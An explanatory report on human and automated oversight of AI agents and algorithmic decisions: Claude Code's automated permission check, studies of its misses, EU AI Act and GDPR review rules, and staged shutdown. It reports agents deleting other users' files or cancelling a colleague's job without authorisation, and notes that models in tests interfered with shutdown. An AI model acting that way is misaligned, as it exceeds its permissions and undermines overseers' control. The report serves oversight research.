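Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice helps only if they review more carefully than the testers did. A developer could make such a change in a separate session with few other prompts, ask the agent to list exactly what it will alter, and compare the list with the live system before approving anything.

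### Automated checks and unclear requests

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code could read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. A separate model checked riskier actions, such as shell commands. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations (which might have swayed it) or the results of earlier commands. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

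The check works in two stages, and their settings involve the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms that human reviewers face. The first stage is quick and cautious. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first would block. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

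In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Independent tests suggest this is a serious weakness. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions the user had not authorised. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits that the check never examined, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks.

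*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, but the benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the automated check approved the deletion.

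Across the three products, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-bounds actions. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with an added sentence stating the limits. One sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named part of the software.

| Product | Out-of-bounds actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
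|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checks had mostly been missing information. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help. (Claude Code's check is also inconsistent. It approved 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions the first time and 16 of the same 24 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them.)

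Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some. But the study suggests that a user can prevent many mistakes by stating whose files the agent may change, in which system, and for which project. If the user leaves this out, the agent could ask. One question about whose files to delete is likely to be more useful than 50 requests to approve individual commands, although Yang and colleagues did not test how often an agent would need to ask.

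These findings are compatible with auto mode's 89% in the tester study. An automated check can recognise commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, but it cannot reliably recognise those that are wrong only because of something the user knows and has not said.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

New Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic usage data from February 2026 reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, that share rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

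Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve actions one by one and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes an example of a useful interruption. A user asked an agent to update a project's introductory notes, but it began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request.

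The number of mistakes that users failed to stop isn't in the usage data, so it is unclear whether experienced users supervise better. Users supplied missing information or corrected the agent in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, experienced users supply information or corrections in about 3% of work steps and new users in just under 2%.

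Experienced users might also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, according to Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median work step lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, past Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Among agents that customers built with Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler.

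On this evidence, experienced users check fewer individual actions, and it is unproven that their interruptions make up for this. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers with more experience of agents were no better at catching hidden faults, which is a reason for doubt.

### Who oversees the automated check?

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its tester study supports this argument, at least for prompts that people see dozens of times a session.

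Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant prompts wear people out but draw a different conclusion. They argue that agents make supervision harder because users must do the task and oversee the agent at the same time, and that relying on agents erodes the skills overseers need. They want developers to build in pauses at important moments and displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate overseers and give them ways to keep up their skills.

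Anthropic compared auto mode with ordinary permission prompts, not with a system designed along these lines, so its study doesn't show whether better-designed human approval could compete with an automated check. Human approval would have to improve a lot, since testers missed 86% of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. But with an automated check, users get less practice judging commands, and they still have to judge them when the check keeps blocking the agent.

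Automated approval is becoming normal. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan.

Users cannot easily oversee the check, because an action it wrongly allows looks like any other. The provider can study mistakes across many customers, but it also sells the agent and has an interest in keeping interruptions rare. The check is also not always independent of the agent. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model for both, so the two could misunderstand a request in the same way.

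An organisation that uses agents therefore needs someone to examine what the check allows. Automated approval moves people from what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight to what they call systemic oversight. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent. Deployers should also decide who can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords or require it to repeat a task.

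The reviewer should start with deletions, changes to access rights and anything that affects other people's work, because a random sample can easily miss rare mistakes, as with the bank's handwritten documents. They should check the records of the affected systems instead of the agent's summary. Each mistake can then lead to a standing limit on what agents may do. For example, after an agent cancelled a colleague's job on the cluster, the laboratory could forbid agents to cancel any job that the user has not identified by number.

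## Giving reviewers the authority to overrule the system

A reviewer who spots a wrong output cannot correct it without permission. Even with permission, they may leave it alone if changing it means falling behind or getting into trouble. European law covers formal permission in some detail but leaves most of these working conditions to the employer.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act splits the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely.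 The provider can build in these controls or tell the deployer what to arrange.

The provider of a system that ranks job applicants might add a button that returns a rejected applicant to the shortlist, and advise employers to have a recruiter review some of the rejected applications. But the provider cannot make employers give the recruiter time to do this.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe the system presents a risk, they must stop using it temporarily and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't set a minimum time per case or forbid employers from penalising reviewers for overriding the system.

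*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to cite an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but a record of past overrides and what happened after each one would be better evidence that the person can overrule the system.

The Act adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception could cover many of the cases in which a false match leads to an arrest. Police still may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone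 based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support the development of that knowledge.

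### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of the bias, which is different from reducing it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but even a 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. Conversely, halving a reviewer's caseload might reduce the bias without making the reviewer more aware of it.

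Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that has no effect should not be enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, who controls causes such as workload, training and staffing. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, though they think courts could read a duty to address it into the requirements for competence, training and support. Until that is settled, the deployer can say that the provider was responsible for the warning, and the provider can blame the deployer's caseload.

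A provider that wants to avoid blame might also design its system to make overseers doubt every output. Overseers would then override more outputs, including correct ones. The harm would fall on the deployer and the people whose correct decisions were reversed.

Enforcement is difficult because a single mistake does not prove automation bias. A reviewer who approved a wrong refusal may have considered it carefully and still misjudged it. People may also disagree about the right answer. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the employer invites four men and three women to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds.

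Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review. Time stamps showing that someone approved 400 refusals in an hour would be stronger evidence than any single refusal.

Some systems may fall outside the duty because providers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can give a tool meant only to support a decision far more influence than its provider intended. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and ideally to bind deployers as well as providers.

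### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent are exempt, but they require safeguards, including ways to obtain a human decision. An organisation can avoid the ban by showing that a person made the decision, so courts have to judge whether that person's involvement was real.

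The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal how it had weighted the information. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

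The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a credit agency's score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

After this ruling, the score can still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In Spain, an audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not prove that officers deferred to the system. To show that officers made their own judgements, the police would need records of what each officer checked before agreeing.

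Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A trained reviewer with a working override button satisfies much of what the AI Act requires for oversight, but the system's score may still determine the result.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Uber used software with dozens of rules to flag possible fraud by drivers. The company said two members of a specialist team then investigated and had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

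In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The court found the reviews in these three cases to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

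An interview was therefore enough to show meaningful human review, but agreement between two employees was not. The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, and its staff may have done more than the company documented. Deployers that want to rely on human review should record what the reviewer examined besides the system's output, whether the affected person had a chance to respond, and how this affected the decision.

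The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same day. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Ola's drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how the company allocated rides. Both companies argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. The court found that this did not justify leaving drivers without an explanation. A driver who does not know that the software flagged a trip because of a detour would not know to tell a reviewer that the road was closed.

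In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, much more than the earlier cases had cost the company. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the investigation, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had, without human intervention, temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

Uber disputes this. The company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, according to a Reuters report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Uber also plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

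The Dutch regulator has also proposed a test for meaningful intervention. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the regulator's 2025 draft would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The second requirement matters because a reviewer who could overrule the algorithm but never does gives the affected person no protection.

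Human review may not be practical for every decision that Article 22 could cover. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* concerns a collective claim in which a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. Nobody could carefully review each fare before a car sets off, so adding reviewers would not solve the problem. If the claim succeeds, Uber may have to change how it sets pay.

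### The British test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

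The wording is close to the Amsterdam court's approach, but failing the test has different consequences. In the EU, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British company with symbolic reviewers could therefore often make its process lawful by admitting that the decisions are automated and providing these safeguards.

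### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

One of the best-known accounts of review in name only concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. If it was not, a doctor could sign off the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file.

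Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 15,000 hours at the three minutes each that the benefits agency's reviewers needed for a proper check.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that the software did not use AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. However, patients can still be billed for treatment that the insurer refuses to cover. Nobody can judge in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test. If the review only checks whether a code appears on a list, a doctor adds nothing to it, and Cigna could have presented the denials as automated.

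Patients brought a class action, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. The law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would still have to look at how the professional reached the decision.

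### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The 2025 EDPS report lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight, some about the technology and others about the people and organisations that use it. The table gives five that relate to authority.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened in practice |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, used an algorithm to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score. |
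| Overseers can override the system | Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country used a tool to assess the risk of partner violence, often without enough training to interpret its scores. |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch errors, but many lacked the time or tools to do so. |
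| People and machines work better together | Boeing relied on pilots to deal with situations that automatic controls on the 737 MAX could not handle. Poor training and limited information made it hard to override the controls, which contributed to two fatal crashes. |

These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often. Several rest on press reports, and the Watson account cites a blog post. Still, the Polish case shows why checking the software is not enough. An inspector would have found a working override, and would have learned about the ban only by talking to the advisers.

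### Working conditions that make authority real

Time is the easiest condition to check. An organisation can compare the minutes a proper review takes with the minutes reviewers have, as in the benefits agency's staffing calculation. The EDPS notes that the time needed depends on the question. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photo shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The reviewer also has to finish before the decision takes effect, because even a caseworker with half an hour per case has no real authority if the system stops the payment first.

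Targets can take that time away, as they did in the Robodebt scheme. Reviewers can also face less explicit pressure. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one without that aim, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers with the authority to override a system may not use it to help an applicant if they think the employer would prefer the unfair result.

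An override often needs more paperwork than an approval. Each of the benefits agency's 84 reviewers handles about 120 cases a day and makes about seven overrides. Writing up the overrides at ten minutes each takes more than an hour, in which the reviewer could handle about 22 more cases. If the agency still expects 120 cases, the reviewer can meet the target only by checking less carefully or overriding less often. The agency should count the writing time as part of the work and ask for a brief reason for approvals too, so that agreeing is not always the quickest option.

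The EDPS warns that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to be right. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output can share the blame with the software, whereas a wrong override looks like the reviewer's own mistake.

This fear can defeat the purpose of review even when the rules seem fair. Most of the benefits agency's overrides were wrong, but review was still worthwhile when missed errors were far more harmful than wrong overrides. A manager who disciplined staff for every wrong override would soon see very few overrides, including correct ones. It is better to judge reviewers on whether they looked at the right evidence and gave a reason that made sense at the time. Managers can then deal with carelessness without punishing honest mistakes.

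Finally, reviewers need access to someone who can change the system. A caseworker who keeps correcting the same error, such as counting a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income, protects only the applicants whose files they see. Outside experts can lack this access too. According to the EDPS, when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's exam algorithm, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A deployer should name a person who must answer reports of repeated errors by a set date and can restrict the system while the provider investigates.

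### Who takes the blame

An organisation can still use an overseer without real authority as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system", in Elish's words quoted by the EDPS, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

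In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Pilot error was part of the cause, but so were the decisions that had given the pilots so little practice at flying without automation.

It can be hard to decide how much blame an overseer deserves. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. The driver had a duty to watch the road and was able to brake. But US investigators found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

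Investigators can use Sterz and colleagues' conditions to divide responsibility. If the overseer lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent the harm, investigators should turn to whoever designed the job. The EDPS similarly recommends asking why a system produced more alerts than an operator could handle before asking why the operator missed one.

### The case against relying on human oversight

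Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government can answer concerns about an unreliable system by promising that a person will check its output. The agency can then use the system, while the reviewer becomes responsible for its mistakes.

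The evidence on human review gives the first claim considerable support, though some reviewers do better than the algorithm. The second is harder to measure because nobody can observe which systems governments would have abandoned without the promise of human review. Watson for Oncology is consistent with the second claim, since its providers relied on doctors to catch its errors.

One argument for human reviewers is that only a person can correct a wrong decision. A driver whose account the software blocked by mistake needs to reach someone who can listen to an explanation and restore the account. Some mistakes also depend on facts that no system has, such as that an employer issued a payslip in the wrong name.

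Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would have a chance to review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This would shift the burden of proof from the reviewer, who now has to catch the system's errors, to the agency that wants to use it. The main drawback is delay, which also harms people if the existing manual process is slow or unfair.

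The reply justifies keeping people who can correct decisions, but not requiring someone to approve every output. An agency could stop routine review where it does more harm than good and still employ caseworkers with the time and authority to reopen any case. But these caseworkers would mostly see the cases of people who complain. Someone who does not realise that a benefit payment is too low will not appeal, so the agency would also have to check a sample of unchallenged decisions.

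## Stopping a running system and doing without it

When the system itself has gone wrong, someone has to stop it, not just reopen individual cases, and the organisation has to do the work another way until the system is safe to restart. A complete stop prevents new actions, deals with unfinished ones, leaves everything in a safe state and preserves a record of what happened.

### What stopping means for a car, a benefits system and an agent

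For a driverless car, the safe state is usually parked out of traffic. Cutting the power in the middle lane at 65 miles an hour, when the car is covering about 95 feet a second, would endanger everyone behind it. The software has to keep steering until the car reaches a shoulder or an exit, so part of the system must keep working while the rest stops.

Switching off everything in a benefits system can be the most harmful choice, because people who are due a payment will not get it. It is safer to keep paying existing claimants the last amount known to be right, issue no new refusals, and send new claims to caseworkers. The agency will overpay some people, and should decide beforehand whether it will ask for the money back.

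Stopping a software agent may not stop what it has started. After the user closes the window, a job may still be running on the cluster, and a scheduled task may still start at midnight. An agent stopped while moving 1,000 files may have moved 600, and someone then needs a list of those files to finish the move or reverse it.

| | Driverless car | Benefits system | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
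| End new actions | Accept no new rides | Make no new decisions | Run no new commands |
| Deal with half-done actions | Take passengers to a place where they can get out | Hold decisions whose letters or payments have not gone out | Finish or undo partial changes, and end any jobs it started |
| Reach a safe state | Parked out of traffic | Existing payments continue and caseworkers take new claims | Nothing it started is running, and its passwords no longer work |
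| Preserve the record | Sensor data and software version | Every decision since the fault began | Its commands, and the logs of the systems it changed |

The quickest repair is often to reinstall the software, which can erase the record, so staff should first copy the logs, settings and version number. The benefits agency also needs the record to find everyone whose decision it has to correct. An AI agent's log should be kept on a system that the agent cannot change.

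The three systems also differ in how fast a stop has to work. The benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or about 21 a minute. If it takes 10 minutes to reach a manager who can order a stop and another 20 for IT staff to carry it out, the system makes about 625 more decisions before it stops. If nobody notices the fault for two days, it makes 20,000, and rechecking them would occupy all 84 reviewers for two days. The agency therefore gains more from noticing faults sooner than from stopping the system faster. On a freeway there is no time to phone anyone, so the car's own software has to begin the stop.

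Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and the provider of benefits software may not know when the agency sends its payment file to the bank, so the two have to work out the details together before launch. The clause also does not require the agency to have any other way of processing claims.

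### Five levels of stopping

An organisation can stop a single task, stop using a supplier entirely, or do something in between. The times in the table are rough guides, and a deployer should measure its own.

| Level | Who usually holds the control | How quickly it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | The user or the overseer on duty | Seconds | Other tasks, and anything the paused task has already started |
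| Withdraw access rights | The deployer's IT or security staff | Minutes, or longer if open sessions stay valid | The model, which can still answer questions but cannot reach files or accounts |
| Disable a feature | The deployer's administrator or the provider | Minutes to hours | The system's other features, which may have the same fault |
| Return to an earlier version | The provider, or the deployer if it runs the model itself | Hours to days | The whole system, with the older version's faults |
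| End the supplier's service | The deployer's management, the supplier or a government | Minutes to block, months to replace | All the work that relied on the service, now without it |

Stopping only the parts affected by the fault does the least damage. When it is unclear how far the fault extends, as it may be in the first few minutes, it is usually better to stop more than seems necessary and restore parts later, as long as the fallback can handle the load.

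The person who notices a fault can often stop only a small part of the system. Users can interrupt their own agents, and a caseworker can put one claim on hold, but to stop anything more they have to call someone else, who must be reachable at night and at weekends too.

Withdrawing access rights is useful when nobody understands what an agent is doing, because it works whatever the agent's plan is. IT staff need a list of every password and key the agent holds, including any it uses through its user's own account. They have to close open sessions as well as block new ones. However, withdrawing access can cut the agent off halfway through a change.

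A hospital can stop its CT tool from reordering the worklist and keep the flags, but the tool would still miss the same bleeds.

Going back to an earlier version works only if that version still exists and is still compatible with the surrounding software. A deployer that uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep old versions available, so the contract should state for how long. Going back also doesn't undo decisions the faulty version has already made.

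All these controls are more dependable if they work from outside the model. In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, Microsoft would have to test whether its models follow the code. A deployer that can withdraw an agent's passwords and end its process from outside depends less on whether the model complies.

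### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped driving on freeways but continued driving in cities. Part of this was required by an order, and part was the company's choice.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, issued the order. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident on Highway 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while officers were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit, which the public learned of six days later. The restriction prohibits "operating or testing its driverless vehicles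 on all California freeways", according to a DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

The restriction covered only California, despite the headline in Technopolis News. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving. Two, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in the other three, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while it evaluated the cars' performance. It said testing with trained specialists would continue (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

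This partial stop was practical because Waymo's cars could still take city streets, although passengers lost some time. But the pause only limits where the software drives. It does not fix the software, and city streets have roadworks too. Whether the pause is enough depends on how the cars handle those roadworks and on how much less dangerous the same mistake is at lower speeds.

The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV had reason to require this, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, yet cars kept entering construction zones. Either the fix was inadequate or nobody had tested it well enough before freeway driving resumed.

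A restart condition is easier to judge if it includes a number. Suppose Waymo's cars pass 300 freeway closures with a specialist on board and enter none of them. By the same calculation as for the bank's 300 documents, the true rate at which they enter closures is probably below 1%. That could still be almost one in 100, which a regulator might reasonably find too many where people are working on the road.

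### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

Ending a supplier's service can take months, as the US Department of Defense found when it removed Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks. Staff used Claude to analyse information, plan operations and write software. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and it could not fire a weapon.

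The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company agree by 27 February 2026 to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

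President Trump then announced a ban across the federal government with a six-month phase-out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September).

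The Pentagon said the designation was "effective immediately" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but the military kept using Claude in operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

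### How users responded

Many people who had to give up Claude did not want to. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, one IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's rival model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

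Others complied reluctantly. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this" but called the change wasteful. In some cases staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, so a fallback existed, though it reduced productivity.

The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between switching quickly to another supplier and leaving in a way that would let them return. Waiting makes sense for an agency that expects a reversal, since removing a system and reinstalling it is expensive. But if the reason for a stop is an urgent danger, waiting leaves the danger in place. Someone has to check that a system is really off, because users who like it have reasons to keep it on. (Most of these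 accounts are anonymous, and they do not establish how common the delays were.)

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Even by his account, about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude eight days after the 180-day limit.

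### Swapping the model and rebuilding the work

A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Most of the delay comes from everything built around the model. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. Palantir had to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software.

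The replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

| Step | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Install another model | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Start moving operations in Iran | More than a month | Stanley, in Bloomberg Government |
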